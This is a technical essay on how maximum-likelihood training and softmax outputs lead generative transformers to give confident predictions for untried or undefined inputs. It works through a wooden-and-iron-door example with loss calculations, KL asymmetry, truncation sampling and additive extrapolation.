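# Maximum-likelihood training and confident guesses outside the data in generative transformers

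## The problem and the concepts it needs

A generative transformer is a neural network that produces text, images or forecasts of an environment piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over what could come next. Engineers usually train it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters to make the training data as probable as possible. The trained network returns a distribution for every input it can process, including inputs unlike anything in the data and inputs that have no right answer. The output is usually a fluent, specific guess, which researchers call a hallucination when it is false.

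Suppose a model has to learn how a wooden door and an iron door behave from a log of people's attempts to open them. People pushed both doors but used a key only on the wooden one. The table gives the share of attempts that opened the door.

| | Push | Use a key |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden door | 50% | 90% |
| Iron door | 90% | no record |

Nobody tried a key on the iron door because it has no keyhole. The log records only attempts and their results, so it doesn't show that the keyhole is missing. A state-action pair is a situation together with a move made in it. This example has four such pairs, and the log covers three. If the model is given the fourth, trying a key on the iron door, it still returns a probability that the door opens, in the same format as for the other three.

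### From a context to probabilities

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text so far is the context. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lays out the process, the network turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix. That multiplication leaves one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of token k, its probability is

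p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With a vocabulary of two entries, "opens" and "stays shut", logits of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of 90% and 10%, which are correct for a push on the iron door. Equal logits give 50% each.

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which is positive for any finite number, and divides by the total, so the probabilities across the vocabulary always sum to 100%. It also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only their differences. Logits of –47.8 and –50 give the same 90% and 10% as 2.2 and 0. A network could in principle produce very low logits for both outcomes on a strange input, which someone might read as a sign that neither outcome fits, but softmax removes that information.

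To write a longer passage, the program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again. This is what "autoregressive" means. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x_0, …, x_n) = Π_i p(x_i | x_0, …, x_{i–1})

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, shows that a model that continues "She pushed the wooden door and it…" has the same form as a model that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. An episode can be written as a string of tokens, with the task first and then alternating observations and actions. A model trained to predict the next token in that string learns which action tends to follow a given history, which is a policy, and which observation follows a history plus an action, which is a world model. One loss covers both, and only the position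 in the string determines which of the two the network is predicting. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies this idea. Its "language world model" is a text generator that receives the interaction history and an agent's current action and writes the next observation, in seven domains that include web pages, Android screens and computer terminals.

The door log would have the same gap whether it was used as training data for a simulator or written as sentences for a language model. World models that produce video frames often use a sampler over continuous values where a language model uses softmax, but the sampler also returns a frame for any action it receives. Zhu cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences without having learned the consequences of actions accurately, and that ordinary language pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions.

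### Likelihood, coverage, calibration, uncertainty

Likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the recorded data. If half the pushes opened the wooden door, parameters that give 50% for that pair have a higher likelihood than parameters that give 90%. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, averaged over the records. The parameters that minimise it also maximise likelihood. If the model gave the door a 90% chance of opening, the record adds a term of 0.11 when the door opened and 2.3 when it stayed shut. A pair nobody tried adds no term to the average.

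Coverage is how densely the data sample a region of the state-action space. The door log has plenty of records in three cells and none in the fourth. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that world models hallucinate mostly where coverage is low. They use "hallucination" only for output that looks fluent and plausible but doesn't match the real dynamics. Where coverage is low depends on who collected the data. *AnyGoal* (2026) notes that logged transitions generally reflect the state-action pairings chosen by the data-collecting policy, not arbitrary interventions at each state. People at the doors did what seemed sensible to them, so the log is a poor guide to what happens when someone does something that doesn't seem sensible.

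Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 80% of the inputs for which it is 80% confident. The paper reports strong evidence that base language models, meaning models fresh from maximum-likelihood pretraining, are typically calibrated on the next token. A model that gives 50% for pushing the wooden door is calibrated on those pushes. But a model can be calibrated overall without distinguishing between the pairs. If the three recorded pairs were equally common, a model that returned 77% for every attempt on either door would be calibrated too, because 77% is roughly the average. The paper also stresses that calibration depends on the distribution used to measure it. The pair of key and iron door has zero weight in the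 log, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on the log whatever it predicts for that pair.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. It is usually contrasted with aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome itself. According to *JUCAL* (2026), someone who knew the exact outcome probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several outcomes remained possible. After thousands of pushes on the wooden door, there is nothing left to learn about the odds, though nobody can predict the next push. With a door nobody has ever touched, there is epistemic uncertainty because we don't know the odds.

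*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers have attached several different mathematical quantities to each of these terms and then treated them as one. It lists as misleading the claim that a model's epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs outside the data while its aleatoric uncertainty does not. The objection is serious here because a person may know nothing about the fourth cell while the model's prediction for it is as sharp as any other. The criticism leaves the everyday sense of "missing knowledge" intact, but it defeats the assumption that a network's output will show when knowledge is missing.

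### Untried and impossible

If the iron door did have a keyhole, the key would have some true success rate on it, perhaps 90%, perhaps zero, but nobody would have recorded it. The key and door would then be an unobserved pair, one whose outcome exists but is missing from the data. A good response would be a wide distribution over outcomes or an admission of ignorance.

Without the keyhole, the pair is undefined. The key cannot be turned, so there is no rate to estimate, and no distribution over "opens" and "stays shut" applies. The right response is that no such outcome exists.

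Language models face both questions whose answers they failed to learn and questions that have no answer. As an example of the first kind, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. As an example of the second, Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, report models that return 0 for the cotangent of –540°, which is undefined. Du and Hu call such questions structurally impossible because a formal rule excludes every answer. They distinguish them from "epistemic" cases, where a correct answer could exist but the available evidence does not settle it. The two should not be merged, they argue, because they differ in how one establishes the truth and in how models behave when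 researchers intervene on them.

Long before language models, statisticians made the same distinction for empty cells in tables of survey data. A *sampling zero* is a combination that occurs in the population but is missing from the sample, while a *structural zero* is one that cannot occur. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) describes this with three nested sets: all conceivable combinations, those that exist in the population, and those in the survey. It also notes that the data needed to fill the table evenly grow exponentially with the number of variables, so empty cells are normal in any dataset with many variables.

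A generative model should fill some empty cells and leave the others empty, and it can err in either direction. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026) describes both errors. A model that generates valid combinations missing from its training data risks also generating impossible ones, such as children with driving licences, while a more conservative model reproduces only the common patterns in that data. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) notes that many statistical models smooth the data in a way that gives impossible cells non-zero values. Statisticians usually handle these cells, called structural zeros, by deleting their rows or giving them a weight of zero. Either way, the fact that a three-year-old does not attend secondary school has to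 come from a person, because the table does not supply it.

The line between untried and impossible is not always sharp. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* acknowledges that "impossible" sometimes means "very unlikely", with the modeller choosing to rule the combination out. The line also depends on convention. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (Amir and Chang, 2014) uses an example with a locked door and three keys, in which trying a wrong key is a valid action that leaves the door locked. Someone could treat the blank iron door the same way, by letting the visitor scrape a key against the metal and recording "stays shut", which would make the undefined pair an ordinary one.

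That works only when the attempt leaves the world in a state one can write down. The cotangent of –540° is undefined, and an illegal chess move leads to no legal position, so neither has an outcome to report. Amir and Chang's own formalism allows for such cases by treating transitions as partial functions, in which a state and an action have either one outcome or none.

### Why the log cannot tell them apart

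Suppose two worlds differ only in whether the iron door has a keyhole. Nobody used a key on the door in either world, in the first because pushing it works nine times out of ten, and in the second because there was nowhere to put a key. Both worlds therefore produce the same log. A training procedure is a function from logs to models, so it must produce the same model in both worlds (or the same distribution of models, if training involves chance). A better architecture or a longer training run does not help, because the log is still the same.

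The argument applies only if the log records nothing but successes. An entry such as "tried the key, found no keyhole" would settle the matter. Outside information might also settle it, and language models often have some, because their training text includes remarks about doors and keyholes as well as records of people opening doors. But the theory is discouraging for a model that has only the record of what worked.

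In automated planning, an action's precondition is what must be true before anyone can perform it. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) shows that learning preconditions from recorded trajectories is a case of learning a yes/no function from positive examples alone. A safe learner, which never permits an action whose real precondition fails, cannot learn even a condition as simple as "x is at most y" from such examples.

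*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines when a detector can determine whether a language model ever produces a falsehood. The detector receives true statements one at a time, with every true statement appearing eventually, and can check whether any given string is among the model's possible outputs. After some finite time, it must settle on the correct verdict. The paper proves that this is possible exactly when the detector could identify which of the candidate worlds it is in from the true statements alone, which it could not do for most collections of candidate worlds. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection.

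The theorem is abstract: it leaves out prompts, sets no limit on computing power, and uses "eventually" for what can be a very long time. But its generous set-up strengthens the negative half, because the detector fails even though it is guaranteed to receive every truth eventually, a guarantee the door log does not provide.

Checking the predicted state by itself is not enough either, because a state can look normal and still not follow from the action taken. *MEND* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations in world models, separates predicted states that no action could produce from those that some action could produce, but not the one taken. An iron door that melts into the floor is an error of the first kind. An iron door standing open after someone "used a key" is an error of the second kind, and it is much harder to catch because the log contains many iron doors standing open after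 a push.

### Low confidence, ignorance and invalidity

Three different responses can look like caution. One is a low-confidence prediction, such as "opens 50%, stays shut 50%" for the key and the iron door. This still claims that one of the two outcomes will happen, and it is identical to the correct output for pushing the wooden door. Someone who sees only the two numbers cannot tell whether the model has learned from many examples that a door opens half the time or has no information about that door.

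The answer "I don't know what a key does to the iron door" is a refusal based on the model's lack of knowledge, which a few recorded attempts could remedy. The answer "The iron door has no keyhole" means that the action is invalid. This is a claim about the door that can be true or false, and more data won't turn it into a success rate. A planner has good reason to treat the two answers differently, because the first may justify an experiment, while the second may justify looking for another way through.

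Studies of language models often group these responses together as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and its listed forms include both refuting the query and declining for lack of knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, accepts "I don't know", a statement of high uncertainty, or an objection to the question itself. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) puts invalid premises in a separate category. The broad definition is reasonable for a benchmark that measures only whether a model avoided making something up. But a model can score high on abstention while answering "I don't know" when asked for the cotangent of –540°, which is better than answering 0 but still wrong, because the cotangent is undefined there. Refusals of harmful requests are a separate subject because they rest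 on norms about what a model should do, although they resemble knowledge-based refusals on the surface (Son, Kim and colleagues, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, 2026).

Whether a model can produce any of these responses depends first on its possible outputs. Of these responses, the two-entry door model can return only a wide distribution, because "unknown" and "no keyhole" are not in its vocabulary. A language model can write both, but it has no separate output for them. "I don't know" is a string of tokens that competes for probability with "it opens" under the same softmax.

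## What the likelihood objective rewards and what it ignores

Suppose an engineer adds a third output, "undefined", to the door model so that it can give the right answer for the key and the iron door. Whether the model ever gives that answer depends on how training changes the probability of "undefined".

### The loss as a sum over contexts

Cross-entropy is an average over records, but one can group the records by context before averaging. Write w(c) for the share of records with context c, p(y|c) for how often outcome y followed that context, and q(y|c) for the probability the model gives to y. The expected loss is

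L = Σ_c w(c) · [ –Σ_y p(y|c) ln q(y|c) ]

Adding and subtracting Σ_y p(y|c) ln p(y|c) inside the brackets gives

L = Σ_c w(c) · [ H(p_c) + KL(p_c ‖ q_c) ]

The entropy of the outcomes, H(p_c) = –Σ_y p(y|c) ln p(y|c), measures randomness that no model can remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from data to model, KL(p_c ‖ q_c) = Σ_y p(y|c) ln [p(y|c) / q(y|c)], is zero when the model's probabilities match the data and positive otherwise. It is the only part of the loss that training can lower.

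If the three recorded pairs are equally common, their entropies are 0.69, 0.33 and 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the lowest possible loss is the mean, 0.448 nats. The model that returned 77% for every attempt has a loss of 0.543 nats, which is 0.095 higher.

The key and the iron door have w = 0, so two models that agree on the three recorded pairs have identical losses even if one gives 99% to "opens" for the fourth pair and the other gives 99% to "undefined". The term in brackets cannot even be computed for that pair. As Kalai and colleagues note, a distribution over texts determines the probabilities of completions only for openings that occur under it, so a context of frequency zero has no p(y|c) to compare the model with.

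Strictly speaking, maximum likelihood on the training log does not reward interpolation, though people sometimes say it does. A network may well interpolate, but it does so because the same parameters serve several pairs, and no term in the training loss depends on how good the result is.

### What a refusal costs on held-out data

Engineers also compare models on held-out records, which the models did not train on. Almost any long passage of held-out text is absent from the training documents, so a language model constantly has to predict from new contexts, and the held-out loss scores those predictions. This comparison does reward interpolation. If the iron door had a keyhole after all, and the held-out log included some attempts with the key that mostly succeeded, a model that had guessed a 90% chance of success from the other pairs would score better than one that had guessed 10%.

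The same reward for hedging applies during training when a model sees each document only once. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that language models often train this way, so each gradient step uses text that is new to the model and that it has to hedge against.

But held-out records, like training records, all include an outcome, so an undefined pair cannot appear among them. Suppose a model moves a share r of its probability to a refusal and scales everything else down to make room. The probability of the recorded outcome falls from q to (1 – r)q, and the loss on that record rises by

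–ln(1 – r)

If a model moves a fraction r of its probability from every possible answer to "undefined", its loss on each record rises by −ln(1 − r) nats. The increase is 0.01 nats at r = 1%, 0.69 at 50%, 2.3 at 90%, and infinite for a model that always refuses. No record has "undefined" as its outcome, so no lower loss elsewhere offsets the increase.

Refusing adds the same loss even when the model has no idea what will happen. For a door that nobody has touched, an even split between "opens" and "stays shut" gives a loss of 0.69 nats whichever happens. Putting half of the probability on a refusal and splitting the rest evenly gives 1.39. A 99% guess gives 4.6 if it turns out wrong. Likelihood therefore favours caution, but only as a wide distribution over outcomes that someone could have recorded. This explains why a model doesn't refuse, but not why its guess is confident.

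Refusing only at undefined pairs would not change a model's loss, because those pairs have zero weight. But the model would need to recognise them, and refusing elsewhere by mistake would raise the loss. A mechanism that misfires on one ordinary context in a hundred, with r = 50%, adds 0.007 nats to the average loss. This increase is small, but a model without the mechanism avoids it.

Language models are in a somewhat better position than the door model because people do write "I don't know", and the loss rewards a model for predicting it. If a refusal follows some question in a share s of the records, the part of the loss that depends on r is

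–s ln r – (1 – s) ln(1 – r)

which is lowest at r = s. The model learns how often writers decline questions of that kind. They declined because of gaps in their own knowledge, which need not match the gaps in the model's. If nearly everyone who writes about a person's birthday knows the date, the model learns that a date comes next, whether or not it has learned which one. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model whose only output is "I don't know" would make no errors, yet would fail at density estimation, which means matching the distribution of the training text and is the basic goal of pretraining.

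### How training suppresses an answer that never occurs

When a model shares parameters between pairs, training on the recorded pairs lowers the probability of "undefined" for the untried pair, even though the training loss does not depend on the prediction for that pair. In a lookup table with separate parameters for every pair, that probability would stay at its initial value.

For a record whose outcome is t, the loss in terms of the logits is

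–ln q_t = –z_t + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the loss with respect to z_t is q_t – 1, and the derivative with respect to any other logit z_k is q_k. Gradient descent subtracts the derivative, so each update raises the logit of the observed outcome and lowers each other logit in proportion to its own current probability. "Undefined" is never the observed outcome, so the derivative for its logit is always its own probability. That probability is positive, so every update lowers the logit.

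In the simplest shared model, each logit is the sum of a term for the door and a term for the action. For the iron door with a key, the model adds the iron-door term, learned from pushes on the iron door, to the key term, learned from keys in the wooden door. All the terms start at zero, so each of the three outputs starts at 33% for every combination of door and action. We then average the loss over the three recorded pairs and take one gradient step of size 1.

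Only one of the three pairs involves the iron door, so the gradient of its term for "undefined" is a third of 33%, or 0.111, and the term moves to –0.111. For "opens", the data show 90% where the model gave 33%, so the gradient is (0.333 – 0.9)/3 = –0.189 and the term moves up by that amount. The key terms change by the same amounts, because keys opened the wooden door 90% of the time too. Adding the two terms gives the model's new prediction for the pair nobody tried:

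| Output | Iron-door term | Key term | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | +0.189 | +0.189 | +0.378 | 47% |
| Stays shut | –0.078 | –0.078 | –0.156 | 27% |
| Undefined | –0.111 | –0.111 | –0.222 | 26% |

The probability of the right answer has fallen from 33% to about 26% at a pair with no records, and to between 20% and 23% at the recorded pairs. Further steps lower it at all four pairs, because both of its terms always have a positive gradient. The decline slows as the probability shrinks, and with plain gradient descent each halving eventually takes about twice as many steps as the one before. Nothing in the log reverses the decline.

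A transformer's final layer works the same way, but with vectors instead of single numbers. Each output's logit is the dot product of its own vector and the hidden state, the network's final vector for the context. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) analyses a word that never appears in the training text, holding all other parameters fixed. If some direction points away from every hidden state in training, the loss keeps falling as the word's vector grows in that direction, so no finite vector is best. The paper proves that such a direction exists exactly when the smallest convex region containing all the hidden states excludes the origin, and argues that this is almost always so in practice.

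As a side effect of maximum-likelihood training, the vectors of rare words crowd together. To find out why, *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) split the gradient on rare words into a pull towards contexts where the word came next and pushes away from all other contexts, then switched off parts of it during training. The main cause turned out to be the push away from contexts where a common word came next.

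Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, found the older account incomplete because it left out that the push scales with the word's probability. When this is included, the updates across the vocabulary sum to zero under plain gradient descent, so the average vector does not move. They trace the collective drift to Adam, the optimiser most engineers use for language models, which enlarges the updates for rare words. For an output that never occurs, this should partly offset the weakening of the push, so suppression may be faster in a real model than in the door example.

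Real vocabularies contain outputs in this position. Engineers usually build the tokenizer from a different dataset than the one they train the model on, so some tokens in the vocabulary rarely or never appear in the training text. Others are placeholders reserved for future use. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that the output vectors of such tokens move in a common direction, which lets the model reliably give them highly negative logits. They tested suspected under-trained tokens with repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely to come next, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary in the models they tested.

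An "undefined" token that no training document used would likely also end up with a very low probability, even after a prompt that called for it. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it covers only hidden states that occurred in training. A strange enough input could produce a hidden state on the other side of the origin, where the suppressed token would get a high logit. However, the suppression held for Land and Bartolo's repetitive prompts, which were not typical text.

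### Wrong outcomes in familiar contexts

In contexts that the data cover well, maximum likelihood also leads models to leave some probability on outcomes that never follow, because the loss treats errors asymmetrically. A model that gives an observed outcome a probability of one in a million incurs a loss of 13.8 nats on that record, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Putting 1% of the probability on something impossible adds only –ln(0.99), or 0.01 nats, per record.

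The divergence in the loss runs from data to model and is often called forward KL. The reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

KL(q_c ‖ p_c) = Σ_y q(y|c) ln [q(y|c) / p(y|c)]

It averages over the model's predictions instead of over actual outcomes. For example, we can compare two flawed models of pushing the iron door, when a push opens the door 90% of the time and never melts it.

| | Opens | Stays shut | Melts | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
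|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 10% | 0% | | |
| Model that hedges | 89.1% | 9.9% | 1% | 0.01 | infinite |
| Model that commits | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.105 |

Forward KL can be finite for a model that sometimes predicts a melting door, which never occurs in the data, but it is infinite for a model that gives zero probability to a stuck door, which does occur. Reverse KL does the opposite. Statisticians call forward KL zero-avoiding and reverse KL zero-forcing.

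When a model is too simple for its data, maximum-likelihood training makes it cover every common type of example and put much of its probability in between, where there are no data (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016, *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*). For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters peaks in the gap between them. Finn and colleagues gave unrealistic images and nonsensical sentences as examples of what such a model would generate.

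Modern language models have far more capacity, which weakens this argument. With unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, a model trained by maximum likelihood would match the true distribution, including its zero probabilities. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, concede this but argue that the asymmetry still matters when data are finite and noisy. They tested this on artificial languages in which each word depends only on the previous one and the impossible transitions are known. In one set, half of all transitions were impossible.

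With a vocabulary of 20 words, the total probability that maximum likelihood left on impossible next words works out to about 0.14% per context on average. With 1,000 words and the same number of training sequences, it is about 44%, hardly better than the 50% of a uniform guess. Training on reverse KL cut both totals to less than 0.1%, partly by dropping many possible words too. But it fit the true distribution much worse overall. On a distance measure where zero is a perfect fit, it scored 0.136 against 0.0007 for maximum likelihood in the small language, and 0.685 against 0.293 in the large one.

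Outside such experiments, nobody can compute the reverse KL for text, because it requires the true probability of whatever the model generates. Maximum likelihood needs only samples of what people wrote, which is a large part of its appeal. Over whole sequences, forward KL weights a context by how often it occurs in the data, while reverse KL weights it by how often the model generates it. A text that the model generates but no human would write therefore has no weight in forward KL and a great deal in reverse KL. Reverse KL would not help with the key and the iron door, because the user supplies that pair, not the model.

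### Smoothing, and removing it again

Hewitt and colleagues turned the asymmetry into a simple description of what a language model has learned. Because an observed word with probability zero means an infinite loss, a model must either know exactly which words are impossible in each context, which is very hard, or keep a little probability on everything. They write the model's distribution as a mixture:

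q(y|c) = λ_c · p*(y|c) + (1 – λ_c) · u(y|c)

Here p* is the true distribution of language, u is a smoothing distribution close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ_c is near 1, with 0.8 suggested as an example of its lower limit.

Older language models worked by counting. A 5-gram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous four, using how often each continuation occurred in the training data. Most counts are zero, so engineers had to add smoothing by hand, giving unseen continuations some probability to avoid infinite losses. Hewitt and colleagues generated text from a 5-gram model with uniform smoothing, and it became a string of unrelated words as soon as the model drew a word that only the smoothing had made possible. The new four-word history had never occurred in the data, so the model could predict only from the smoothing distribution.

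A small error in a familiar context can move the model to a context that never appeared in training, where the training loss placed no direct constraint on its predictions. The chance of this grows with the length of the generated text. If the model puts 0.1% of its probability on impossible tokens at each step, the chance of drawing at least one in 1,000 tokens is 63%.

The usual remedy is truncation sampling, in which the program sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero at each step and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 90% or 95%. In the mixture picture, truncation is "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the set of truly possible words.

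The picture also yields a test for the cutoff. With λ at least 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000, smoothing can contribute at most about 0.2/50,000, or four in a million, to any one word. A word well above that must be possible. Top-p sampling violates this principle. GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, gave 96% to "Trump" after the opening "Donald", so top-p at 95% removed every other Donald. Hewitt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Epsilon-sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability ε, and eta-sampling lowers this threshold when the distribution is very spread out, using

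η = min(ε, √ε · exp(–h))

where h is the entropy of the model's prediction.

Human judges who compared long documents preferred eta-sampling to top-p by 53% to 40% in the larger of two studies. The methods scored about equally on an automatic measure of text quality. All the tests used GPT-2 on English text. Hewitt and colleagues call their mixture assumption idealised, and they say its most tenuous part is the idea that models estimate spread-out distributions better than concentrated ones.

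### Later tests of the smoothing account

One can measure directly how much probability a model wastes on continuations known to be impossible. Some sequences of tokens can never come out of a given tokenizer, because it would have split the same text differently. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports how much the loss falls when one removes the tokens that would create such sequences and rescales the remaining probabilities. The improvement at each step is again –ln(1 – r), with r now the probability on invalid tokens. It averaged 0.00029 nats per byte for the OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters and 0.00021 for the one with 7 billion. If a token averages four bytes, invalid tokens received about 0.1% of the probability, and less in the larger model. But this is an easy case, because every training document follows the tokenizer's rules, so the result is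 weak evidence about outcomes that are impossible for reasons the data seldom show.

A test with ordinary words is harder because nobody knows which ones are truly impossible. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) instead ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia text through five open models and counted how often the writer's next token fell outside the cutoff. Common settings excluded 8% to 18% of the human tokens. People used words from the tail of the distribution about as often as the models' probabilities imply, whereas they would have used them much less often if the tail were mostly smoothing. Top-p at 90% removed about 8% of the probability and 8.8% of the human tokens, and an epsilon threshold of 0.0003 removed about 4% of the probability and 4.2% of the tokens.

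This is evidence against a large uniform component in these models, at least on average. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that an aggregate match does not establish that a model is calibrated or rule out model error. Too much probability on the tail in some contexts could cancel too little in others. The same experiment supports Hewitt and colleagues on the choice of cutoff. In every model, both epsilon- and eta-sampling had a setting that excluded fewer human tokens than top-p at 90% while keeping 23% to 38% fewer candidates on average.

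It is less clear how much the choice matters for answers. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts roughly a dozen truncation rules in use and shows that nearly all of them keep the most likely tokens and differ only in where they stop. On mathematics and science questions, the most and least restrictive settings almost always produced different texts from the same random draws, but accuracy differed by no more than 2.4 percentage points in the eight comparisons that measured it. The paper also cites a re-examination of min-p, a newer rule that sets its threshold relative to the most likely token. Min-p's reported advantage disappeared when every method was tuned equally. These tasks have a single correct answer, so the results don't contradict the human preferences for long documents, but they suggest that cutting off the tail does little to make a modern model's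 answers more correct.

None of these rules can make a model refuse, because the probabilities of the remaining tokens are always rescaled to add up to 100%. For the key and the iron door, the single training step above left 47% on "opens", 27% on "stays shut" and 26% on "undefined". Top-p sampling at 70% would keep the first two, which add up to 74%, and remove "undefined". Truncation relies on low probability as a sign that an outcome is impossible. For this pair, "undefined" is the only correct output, and it has the lowest probability because it never appeared in the log.

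## How the network fills in unseen regions

The training loss doesn't include unseen pairs, so the parameters they share with recorded pairs determine the model's predictions for them. In the additive door model, where each logit is a door term plus an action term, one gradient step raised the probability of "opens" to 47% for the key and the iron door. Training to convergence raises it much further.

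### Adding up familiar parts

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the door opens divided by the probability that it stays shut. A push on the wooden door has odds of 1, and the other two recorded pairs have odds of 9. By the end of training, "undefined" has almost no probability left, so we can ignore it. Adding logits multiplies odds. Replacing the wooden door with the iron one multiplies the odds by 9, and replacing the push with the key multiplies them by 9 again. The model's odds for the key and the iron door are therefore

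1 × 9 × 9 = 81

which is a probability of 81/82, or 98.8%. Every additive model that fits the three recorded pairs gives this number.

The model is now more confident about the one pair without data than about any pair with data. This is extrapolation, because the prediction lies beyond every recorded value. On the probability scale, adding two gains of 40 points to 50% would give 130%, an obvious mistake. The logit scale keeps the result below 100%, so the mistake looks like near certainty.

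A lookup table fits the log equally well, but its fourth cell stays at its starting value, 50% if all logits start at zero. Most networks fall somewhere between the table and the additive model, because they can learn about a particular combination as well as about its parts. Suppose the model has shared terms and also a term for each pair, all starting at zero, and gradient descent uses a learning rate for the pair terms that is c times the rate for the shared ones. The model fits the recorded pairs perfectly for every c, and its log-odds for the fourth pair work out to

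2 ln 9 / (2 + c – 2/(2 + c))

| Learning rate of pair terms, relative to shared terms (c) | Probability that a key opens the iron door |
|---|---|
| 0 (purely additive) | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 97.9% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 10 | 59% |
| very large (almost a lookup table) | 50% |

Pair terms learn part of what the shared terms would otherwise learn. Training never updates the term for the key and the iron door, so it stays at zero.

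Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, proved a general version of this result for kernel models. A kernel model predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, and it approximates a very wide neural network under some conditions. If the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, the model's output for an unseen pair is always a sum of one value for each component. Terms specific to individual pairs let the model fit any training data, but they contribute nothing to its output for unseen pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the distortion from partly memorising the training pairs a "memorization leak". They report that the theory also described the behaviour of convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers on tasks with this structure.

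The missing keyhole affects the outcome only when the key and the iron door are combined, so its effect belongs in the pair term. The pair term is zero for a pair without records, so the model predicts as if the key and the door had no special relationship. This default is reasonable for most combinations but wrong for this one.

If the iron door had a keyhole and the two effects were independent on the logit scale, 98.8% would be correct. Assuming additivity also greatly reduces the data needed. With 100 doors and 100 actions there are 10,000 pairs, but an additive model has only 199 free numbers to learn for the log-odds, so a few hundred well-chosen pairs could determine all the others. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) describes several proofs that models that add up contributions from individual features generalise correctly to new combinations of familiar feature values, but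 it calls their additive assumption restrictive. Lippl and Stachenfeld give an example where the assumption fails. Their kernel models cannot infer that A equals C from examples showing that A equals B and B equals C, because whether two things are equal depends on the pair.

A large language model's predictions for different contexts are strongly related, even though the model is not additive in words. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arranged a model's logits in a matrix with a row for each context and columns for possible continuations. Across a wide range of modern models, the matrix had low approximate rank, which means that each row is close to a weighted sum of a limited number of shared patterns. They could also generate a coherent continuation of one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated or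 nonsensical prompts. This structure was absent at the start of training and emerged early in pretraining. It shows that the logits in one context strongly constrain those in another, though the resulting predictions can still be wrong.

### What makes a transformer smooth

Loosely, a function is smooth if similar inputs produce similar outputs. Every operation that a standard transformer applies to its token vectors is continuous, so a small enough difference between the vectors for "oaken" and "wooden" produces only a small difference in the logits. This follows from the formulas for any choice of weights. Words with similar uses have been observed to get similar vectors during training, but nothing guarantees that they will.

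At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can read, with positive weights that sum to 1. The average lies between those vectors, so an unusual combination of tokens produces a blend of their vectors, not an error signal. But the weights come from a softmax, and large scores can make them switch abruptly. If the difference between two tokens' scores is ten times the value of some feature, moving the feature from –0.3 to +0.3 moves the weight on one token from 5% to 95%. Larger parameters make the switch sharper, so the formula sets no limit on how steeply a transformer's output can change.

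The network must be sensitive to some small changes in its input. Inserting "never" into a sentence about a key, for example, should change the prediction a lot. This sensitivity also makes it possible to create adversarial inputs by searching for a tiny change that flips the output.

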